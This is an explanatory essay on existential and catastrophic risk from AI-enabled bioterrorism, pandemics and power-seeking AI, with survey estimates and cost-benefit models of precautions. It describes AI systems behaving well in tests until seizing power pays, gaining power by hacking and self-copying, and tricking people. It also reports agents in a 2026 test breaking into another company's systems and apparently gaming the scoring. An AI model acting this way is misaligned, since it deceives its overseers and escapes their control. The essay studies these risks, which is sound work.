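Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might give more people the skills that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated this effect for lone attackers, meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He put the chance that they cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths at 0.15% a year. He estimated that this would rise to about 1% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan attacks, and if nobody took further precautions.

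Righetti is very uncertain about these figures, and his 90% range for the higher one is 0.15% to 13%. The experts and superforecasters who reviewed his work gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% and 0.6%. His central estimate for the deaths in such an epidemic is 2.5 million, or about 0.03% of humanity, so even a large increase in this risk would mostly add disasters that civilisation survives. His estimates exclude larger groups and states.

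The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

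When Parry and colleagues later asked 77 other forecasters about a similar event, the median forecast was still 0.3%, so it would be hasty to conclude that the risk is now 1.5%. People may be bad at predicting how much a test result will change their minds, or the later group may have had a lower opinion of the test than the earlier group did.

Precautions could matter as much as capabilities. The experts in the 2025 survey gave a median estimate of 1.25% for a world in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza. Their median fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

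### A trial with novices

For an AI model, doing well on a written test is different from helping a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest experiment so far on whether AI models give beginners this help. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of summer 2025, without the models' usual safety filters. The participants had eight weeks to work on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The tasks used a harmless virus.

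On the main measure, completing all three core tasks, 4 of 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further before getting stuck. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

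Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. After the forecasters learned the result, their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The trial is good evidence that the AI models of 2025 did not turn most beginners into virologists, but much weaker evidence about newer models. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a picture of their work. People with more experience might recognise bad advice and get more out of good advice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case. But they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker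 would have to find without getting caught.

Other tools could reduce the need for practical skill. NTI's *Risky Business* describes automated laboratories that people can use remotely, and says that within a decade AI may be able to run research in them without human involvement.

AI developers have been more worried than the trial alone would justify. Righetti quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Hong and colleagues cite 2026 documents from OpenAI and Anthropic as part of the evidence that AI does well on tests of biological knowledge. These results show that the models know more, but the trial is a reason to doubt that beginners can use all of that knowledge. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would be much more informative. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed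 in such a repeat. If 25% of that group succeeded, compared with only 5% of the group without AI, the forecasters would raise their median forecast for the outbreak to 0.7%.

### Whether a pandemic could kill everyone

A disease that killed half of humanity would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave 4 billion people alive. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, to kill the rest, the disease would have to reach remote communities, overcome rare genetic resistance, and defeat every treatment and precaution. The pathogen may also evolve to be less deadly, since strains that kill their hosts quickly have fewer chances to spread.

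Millett and Snyder-Beattie reply that disease has occasionally driven species extinct, mostly amphibians but also a rat species on Christmas Island. Some Native American peoples lost nearly everyone after Europeans arrived, including the Western Abenaki, who lost 98%. These populations faced several new diseases at once and had no immunity. They also argue that the worst features of existing diseases occur separately in nature, but biotechnology might let somebody combine them.

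This makes extinction conceivable but not likely. If 98% of people died today, 160 million would be left, and they could isolate themselves once they understood the danger. The median estimates in the 2008 survey imply that one in five engineered pandemics with a billion deaths would kill everyone, compared with one in a hundred natural ones.

Warnings about mirror life are a stronger argument against the sceptics. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Nobody has created any, but Righetti gives them as an example of a new global catastrophic risk, citing a 2024 article in which Adamala and colleagues warned that they might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. If the bacteria could also live in soil and water, people could not protect themselves just by avoiding those infected, and the bacteria could keep spreading after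 killing their hosts. The usual reasons for expecting survivors would then be much weaker.

Terrorists are currently far from being able to make mirror bacteria. The more immediate danger is that scientists will create them for good reasons, though some who once hoped to do so now oppose it. It is also unclear whether the bacteria would spread as feared, or whether people could survive in sealed shelters. But mirror bacteria are one biological threat that might harm wild nature as well as people, which matters to anyone who values nature.

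### What survivors change for A, B and C

An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people at random would take an average of 27 days from the 235 years A's family has left. A therefore has little to fear from a typical attack of the kind Righetti describes, and more to fear from much larger pandemics.

How much of A's expected loss comes from extinction depends on whose forecasts A believes. If every engineered pandemic that counts as a catastrophe in the tournament kills either 10% of people or everyone, extinction accounts for about 83% of the family's expected loss on the biorisk experts' figures and about 11% on the superforecasters'. A could more or less ignore extinction from nuclear war, but could ignore extinction from engineered pandemics only after deciding that the experts are wrong.

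B has more reason to hope for recovery after a pandemic than after a nuclear war that kills the same number of people, because a pandemic leaves libraries, laboratories and power stations standing. But the survivors might not include anyone who knows how to run them. Apart from Ord's broader figure, the estimates in the table provide little information about the chance of a collapse without recovery.

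For C, whether the risk comes from terrorists or other sources affects which precautions justify the loss of freedom. The earlier surveillance scheme cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and C could accept it if it added less than about 0.95 points to the risk of a permanent tyranny. Suppose that percentage point of risk came entirely from engineered pandemics, but terrorists were responsible for only a fifth of it. Watching private citizens might not reduce the risk from state programmes or accidents, in which case the scheme would cut the risk of extinction by only 0.2 points. C should then accept it only if it added less than about 0.15 points to the risk of tyranny.

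## How likely advanced AI is to cause an existential catastrophe

Many researchers worry that an advanced AI system might make plans to defeat the people trying to stop it, which a pathogen or a nuclear winter cannot do. The system could do this without hating anyone. Money, computers and influence would probably help it achieve whatever goal it had, and people who wanted to switch it off would be in its way.

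### A chain of six claims

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) breaks this worry into six claims about the years up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or strategy | 65% |
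| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't follow all six steps. By May 2022, he had raised his estimate to over 10%.

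The claim about difficulty depends on how developers train AI. They mostly select systems that do well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the goals that result. A system with the wrong goals might behave well in tests because behaving well gets it released. Carlsmith still gives the claim only a 40% probability, since tests may reveal many problems and companies have reasons to avoid selling something dangerous.

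Once in use, a system could gain power by hacking, stealing or earning money, running copies of itself, or persuading people to help it. Carlsmith doesn't assume that one system takes over the world. Chimpanzees have no say in their future even though no single human rules them, and many competing AI systems could leave humans in the same position.

People might catch early failures and respond with recalls, new laws or international agreements. But a system with long-term goals could behave well for years, until seizing power was worth the risk of discovery. Careful developers might also fall behind if safer systems cost more or were less capable.

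Modest changes to these probabilities greatly change the overall probability. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, while lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Long chains of claims can also make the total probability too low. People may hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so each extra claim drives the total down. They may also forget that later claims are often more likely if the earlier ones have come true. Carlsmith checked his answer with three broader claims, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits he already had the original argument in mind, so this isn't an independent check.

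The chain's last step, the 95%, is partly a judgement about values, which A, B and C should make for themselves. Without that step, the chain gives a 5.4% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity. A's family might live comfortably in such a world, as they might under gradual disempowerment. B might accept some AI systems as heirs, but C would lose the most.

### What researchers say

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the latest survey, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Their median estimate was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the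 question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

The answers don't show how much of the 10% is extinction. This matters less to C than to A, who mainly wants to know how likely AI is to kill people. Someone who thinks disempowerment is three times as likely as extinction should count 2.5 of the 10 percentage points as extinction.

Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted replied, and the analysis included 1,580 of them. All had published in leading AI journals or conferences in 2023. AI companies have been publishing less in these venues, so their researchers are probably under-represented. The wording of questions also had a large effect. The median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098. Since similar questions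 produced answers 56 years apart, the 10% might also have been quite different with another wording.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of the extinction question from the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among researchers in 2023, but people who attend such an event are not a random sample.

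Other expert panels use much lower thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if nothing changed, where "catastrophic" meant at least a million deaths (about 0.01% of humanity) or $100 billion of losses. The number of risks above 10% fell to five when the experts assumed practical measures to reduce them, which suggests that precautions matter.

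A survey can also show alarm without giving a probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI. Someone might want this because they think the risk is 50%, or because they think even a 1% risk is too high.

### Prominent individual estimates

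Individual estimates vary much more than the medians. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several estimates of "p(doom)". Some people use the term to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates.

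| Person | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | "Doom" | Not stated | 99.99% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
| Elon Musk | "Doom" | Not stated | About 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | A catastrophic outcome | Not stated | 10% to 25% |
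| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |

Marcus Williams's estimate of 70% assumes that governments and companies do nothing. If he thought there was an even chance of that, it would add only 35 percentage points to his overall estimate. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, gives no figure but thinks an existential catastrophe from AI is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust.

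Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of doom at 10% to 20%. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. But he has also said that anyone who gives such numbers is "just making a wild guess".

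Some warnings are too vague to use in a calculation. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. A "meaningful risk" could be 2% or 20%.

People who work at AI companies may have seen dangers that outsiders haven't. But safety researchers, like the tournament's experts, are probably more worried than most, as Carlsmith says he and the friends he discusses AI with are. For extinction by 2100, the tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3% are still a better starting point than any one person's figure.

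### Whether AI could kill everyone

Some sceptics object that the predictions are too vague to test. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Researchers can't usefully test a forecast of extinction by waiting for the outcome, but they can test parts of the argument, for example by checking whether AI systems behave differently when they appear to be unobserved.

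Others doubt that AI could do enough in the physical world to cause an existential catastrophe. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares making a virus to assembling Lego without instructions. The order, temperature and environment all have to be right, and one mistake can ruin the result. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much more capable AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. This is possible, but the person would face many of the obstacles that defeated Aum Shinrikyo's attempts to make biological weapons.

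In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction at all. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three scenarios, in which AI helps to cause a nuclear war, creates and releases pathogens, or deliberately damages the climate. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* summarises the findings: extinction was possible but extremely difficult to bring about, and pandemics were a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. One of the researchers, Michael Vermeer, explains the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

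Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive. An AI trying to kill everyone would then have to find and kill the survivors or make the places where they lived uninhabitable.

RAND's finding is a good reason to think extinction is much less likely than "doom" in general. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss disempowerment, because an AI could take control without killing everyone, as human conquerors have done. Extinction might also happen slowly, such as after gradual disempowerment. No study can rule out methods that nobody has thought of, although an AI wouldn't necessarily find a method just because it is possible.

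According to The Sociable, RAND thought AI could cause great devastation if people programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions. In 2026, the question of whether AI could get such access without permission became more urgent.

### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test at OpenAI. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet, and that the researchers running the test did not know about the break-in. METR, an independent research group, judged in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

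The breach makes two parts of Carlsmith's chain more believable, because AI agents pursued an aim their developers did not intend and gained access nobody had given them. It is much weaker evidence for the later parts, because the agents did nothing close to $1 trillion of damage and did not keep control of anything important. Present systems cannot make humanity lose control, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, as cited by Axios.

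A failure that people notice can also make later ones less likely. After the breach, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic either called for slowing down or said they were open to it. The breach may have reduced the risk if companies and governments follow through. Failure to do so will suggest that warnings aren't enough.

AI has also become more capable faster than many people expected. The Los Angeles Times reports that by September 2026, AI systems were answering mathematical questions that had been open for decades and helping scientists design viruses. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argued in 2025 that large language models were no longer improving as rapidly as they had in 2022 and 2023, but this is out of date.

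This progress mostly supports the claim that people can build powerful systems. Even if that claim and the one about incentives were certain, Carlsmith's other figures would put the probability of catastrophe at only about 10%. So even very fast progress makes catastrophe likely only if it also makes AI harder to control or correct.

An intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, might make an existential catastrophe more likely by leaving companies less time to understand each new system. A September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers discusses this possibility. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. If so, a company might have weeks instead of years to understand a new system.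 But the trend could slow, for example because experiments need scarce computer chips, and it doesn't show which goals the systems would have.

It therefore seems reasonable to raise older estimates somewhat. Someone who is now confident that AI will be able to replace human labour by 2070 could start from the survey medians for extinction that assume this, which are 1% and 6%. The chance of disempowerment would be higher.

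### Jones on growth and extinction

Unlike nuclear war and bioterrorism, advanced AI might also benefit people, by making them richer and healthier and helping them live much longer. In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks how long a society should use a technology that brings rapid growth but might kill everyone.

In a simple version of his model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g and carries a constant extinction risk of δ per year. Society uses it for T years and then stops. If c₀ is consumption today and u is the value people get from consumption, society should choose T to maximise

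e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first part is the chance of surviving for T years, and the second is how good life will be for the survivors. Another year of AI is worthwhile until

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying.

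Suppose growth is 10% per year, the risk is 1%, and a year of life is now worth six years of consumption. Then society should stop when a year of life is worth ten. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal:

- If each doubling of consumption adds the same value, society should use AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way.
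- If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, society should stop after about four and a half years. People would be 57% richer, and the risk would be about 4%.

If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should not use AI at all. The answer therefore depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows.

When Jones assumes that AI would reduce deaths from ordinary causes, he finds that society should accept a much greater total risk. This is because extra years of life don't lose value in the same way as extra consumption. A rich person may hardly notice another doubling of income but still want another 40 years of life.

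### Bostrom on timing

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers this from the perspective of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, but that it might improve medicine enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Their life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years.

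If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never, and x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

In practice people could also wait for AI to become safer. If p is the risk today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, Bostrom finds that the best time to wait is

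t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1 in 40) and m₁ is the chance with it (1 in 1,400). If the answer is negative, launching at once is best. The table gives some of his results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14 years |
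| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 14 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 4 years | Wait 4.6 years |

Each yearly fall is a proportion of the current risk, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk to 18%. Giving less weight to later years usually makes waiting more attractive, because the centuries of extra life count for less. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% each year, a discount of 3% per year raises the best wait from zero to 29 years.

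Bostrom thinks safety work will go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he suggests moving quickly until it exists and then perhaps pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. He does not recommend any particular policy.

### Why A might accept more risk than B

For both A and B, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the chance of losing what they care about during that year. On Bostrom's figures, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so A has a strong reason to hurry. B's hopes for humanity's learning can be fulfilled after B dies, so the relevant figure for B is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, which may be far lower.

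Suppose superintelligence would be 10% likely to kill everyone if people launched it now, but only 5% likely if they waited 50 years. If it went well, each of the five members of A's family would live 1,400 more years. Launching now would give the family an expected total of 6,300 more years. If the world waited, A, A's partner and A's mother would die before the launch, and the family's expected total would be only about 2,860 years, so A should prefer to launch now.

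B should prefer to wait if other existential risks are only 0.01% per year. Humanity would then have about a 94.5% chance of surviving both the 50-year wait and the launch, compared with 90% if it launched now. Waiting would also postpone some discoveries, but 50 years is only 0.005% of a million years. If the other risks were 0.2% per year and superintelligence would end them, the chance of surviving the wait and the launch would fall to 86%, so B should launch now too.

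Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, reaches a similar conclusion. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thinks that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Making AI safer could therefore lead the people in charge to launch it sooner.

A's family might disagree about when to launch. If the risk is 20% and falls by 10% per year, A's mother, who has 15 years left, would benefit most from an immediate launch, while the children, who have 70 years left, would benefit most from a delay of at least five years. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

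### Objections to the gamble

Much of A's reason to hurry comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the highest risk A should accept, given a choice between building it now and never building it, would fall from about 97% to 30%. Medicine might also slow ageing without superintelligence, and A could then reasonably wait much longer.

People may not want to maximise their expected years of life. Few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, even though the toss leaves their expected years unchanged. Bostrom's later models include some of this caution, which usually makes the best wait before launch longer. He rejects the idea that people gain little from living past about 70, arguing that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness. Someone who thinks those extra years add little should want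 a later launch.

Expected years of life also don't show how a risk is distributed among people. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom can be read as the share of the population that dies. Under the simple model, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people would then be justified if the remaining 4% lived for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that policy, so an increase in average life expectancy cannot be enough to justify a launch.

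People usually care about more than how long they live. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter objected that they also have preferences about their children and about the world going on after them. The reply was that Bostrom's approach may be one part of a more complex view and is worth studying separately. This is fair, but most people are a mixture of A and B, so they should not take A's answer as their own. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who at 58 would himself lose a good deal by waiting, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

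Unlike a patient who chooses surgery for themselves, an AI company would be choosing for eight billion people without their consent, and many of them would refuse. C could object to this even if the launch would probably make most people's lives longer. But C has to ask how anyone would enforce a delay. Bostrom warns that a pause might move AI work to secret or military projects, or lead governments to build a system of control that makes the world more totalitarian. A short pause by a company ahead of its competitors would avoid much of this danger, but it could last only until one of them caught up.

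## Calculating what is at stake for people alive today

People can want these risks reduced without expecting to live 1,400 years or caring about later generations. Shulman and Thornley calculate how much the US government should spend on reducing these risks if it treats its citizens' deaths in a catastrophe the same way as deaths from car crashes or pollution.

### One American's chance of dying

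Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

At a constant rate, this is about 1.85% per decade. They expect the world population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, so if such a catastrophe happened, the average person would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. Multiplying the two gives a 1.03% risk of dying this way over the decade, or about 1% after allowing for Americans who will die of something else first. This is roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

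The three estimates do not cover the same event. Ord's 10% is for existential catastrophes from AI, some of which might leave nearly everyone alive but powerless, so it may be too high for an event with 5 billion deaths. His 3% leaves out pandemics that kill 5 billion people but that humanity recovers from, so it may be too low. The constant rate is also doubtful, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the risk may be lower this decade than in later ones.

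The superforecasters' median forecasts for all causes by 2100 were 9% for a catastrophe and 1% for extinction, or about 1.2% and 0.13% per decade at constant rates. An event that kills 5 billion people lies somewhere between the two in severity, so the true total could well be a tenth of 1.85%.

### The value of a statistical life

Government economists compare lives with dollars using the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $700 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and the lower risk would save one of them on average, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million. It measures what people will pay to avoid small risks, not what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death. US agencies mostly infer it from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs.

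Shulman and Thornley value a statistical life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021. The department's central figure was then $11.8 million. It has since updated its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which now gives a central figure of $14.2 million.

They estimate that a suite of precautions would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. With 330 million Americans, the calculation is as follows:

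1. 0.055% × 330 million = 181,500 American lives saved on average.
2. 181,500 × $7 million = $1.27 trillion.
3. $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion.

The last step discounts the benefit by 7% per year, as if the government paid all the costs now and the benefit came only after ten years. The discounted benefit still exceeds the costs by $246 billion, so the precautions pass the test. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the benefit to them alone is $517 billion.

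The 7% rate is in official guidance again. The Biden administration had replaced the old rates of 3% and 7% with 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The White House budget office withdrew that change in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported in January that the Environmental Protection Agency would stop putting a price on lives in its rules on fine particles and ozone. According to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), the agency's reason was that its old method made its estimates look more certain than they were. This objection is stronger for catastrophes, but leaving a benefit out of the calculation treats it as worth nothing, which is hardly a better estimate.

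The value of a statistical life is probably not the weakest part of this calculation. Cutting the risk by 0.055 percentage points over a decade is a reduction of about 1 in 20,000 per year, which is close to the risks that the studies of wages and prices cover.

### The break-even point

If a cut of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion, a cut worth exactly $400 billion is

0.1 × 400/646 ≈ 0.062 percentage points

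This is the break-even cut in risk. Its size doesn't depend on the initial risk, but it is harder to achieve when the initial risk is lower. If the decade's risk is 1.85%, which is Shulman and Thornley's figure, the precautions have to remove about 3% of it. If the risk is a tenth as large, they have to remove a third of it.

The table shows how the break-even cut changes with the other assumptions.

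| Assumptions | Break-even cut | Share of a 1.85% risk | Share of a 0.185% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million per life, 7% discount | 0.062 points | 3% | 33% |
| The same, counting only Americans alive in 2025 | 0.077 points | 4% | 42% |
| $14.2 million per life, 7% discount | 0.031 points | 1.6% | 16% |
| $14.2 million per life, 3% discount | 0.021 points | 1.1% | 11% |

One can also ask how likely the catastrophe has to be. The break-even probability is the probability at which reducing the risk is just worth its cost:

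p* = C / (f × L)

Here C is the cost of the precautions, f is the share of the risk they remove, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. On the cautious assumptions, a thousandth of L is $646 billion, so L is $646 trillion. The break-even probability is then about 0.6% per decade if the precautions remove a tenth of the risk, and about 6% per decade if they remove only a hundredth.

Someone who can't settle on a probability can still use the formula, because they only have to decide whether the probability is above or below p*. Someone who thinks the precautions would remove a tenth of the risk should support them at a risk of 1.85% and oppose them at 0.185%, unless there are other reasons to take the precautions.

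### How much the money would reduce the risk

The cut of 0.1 points is the weakest number in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley don't derive it. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the precautions would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount, the benefits would be over 20 times the costs.

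Whether the bar is low depends on the size of the risk. If the risk is 1.85%, a cut of 0.1 percentage points removes about a twentieth of it. If it is 0.185%, the same cut removes more than half, and a cut of 0.5 points is impossible. So it is a mistake to lower the estimate of the risk and leave the assumed cut unchanged.

It also matters where the money goes. Their itemised costs come to about $320 billion, which they round up generously. Nearly $300 billion of this is for pandemics, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater. Nuclear weapons and AI get up to $10 billion each. Applying the break-even formula to each part separately gives a rather different picture:

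| Precautions against | Cost over ten years | Risk this decade, from Ord's figures | Share of that risk they must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | $300 billion | 0.30% | 15% |
| Nuclear war | $10 billion | 0.51% | 0.3% |
| AI disasters | $10 billion | 1.05% | 0.15% |

If the risks were ten times lower, the AI work would have to remove only 1.5% of the risk from AI to break even. The pandemic measures could not break even, because they would have to remove more than 100% of the risk from pandemics.

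But the pandemic measures would also help prevent pandemics like COVID-19, and estimating that benefit doesn't require forecasting unprecedented events. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the US $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the measures would have to cut the yearly chance from about 1% to 0.8%, which seems achievable. Preventing such pandemics is probably the best argument for most of the spending.

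There is no such record for AI or nuclear war. Spending $10 billion on AI safety looks like a bargain if it removes even a small share of the risk, but nobody has measured what earlier spending achieved. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that experts disagree about the effects of the nuclear measures they list, some of which need the cooperation of rival governments. They note that the US had already followed one recommendation, to extend New START, but the treaty has since expired.

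One precaution can also reduce the benefit of another. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and the wastewater network would halve the second. Either alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the second precaution would cut it by only another 0.25.

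Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, runs into the same difficulty. He also counts only people alive today. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output per person. For a rough answer he uses

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of GDP to spend on safety, δ is the risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, about 180. The remaining term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a risk of 1% and η at 0.01, the answer is 1.8% of GDP.

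In his full model, society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The answer is so much higher mainly because he assumes that spending works much better. The model assumes that half of the risk can be removed, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. None of these numbers comes from data on AI safety.

Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. On his main assumptions, the break-even probability is roughly a third of 1% over the decade. Gilson (2026) quotes him as saying he is unsure of the right amount but certain that it is far more than anyone spends now. Even 1% of US GDP would be over $310 billion a year, about 300 times what Shulman and Thornley allow for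 AI.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even on very low estimates of the risk. But the paper compares a risky AI with one that is certain to be safe, so this is a price for removing the danger completely, which no available option would do. The paper also takes the perspective of society over an unlimited future, so A can't use its result to work out what safety is worth to people alive today.

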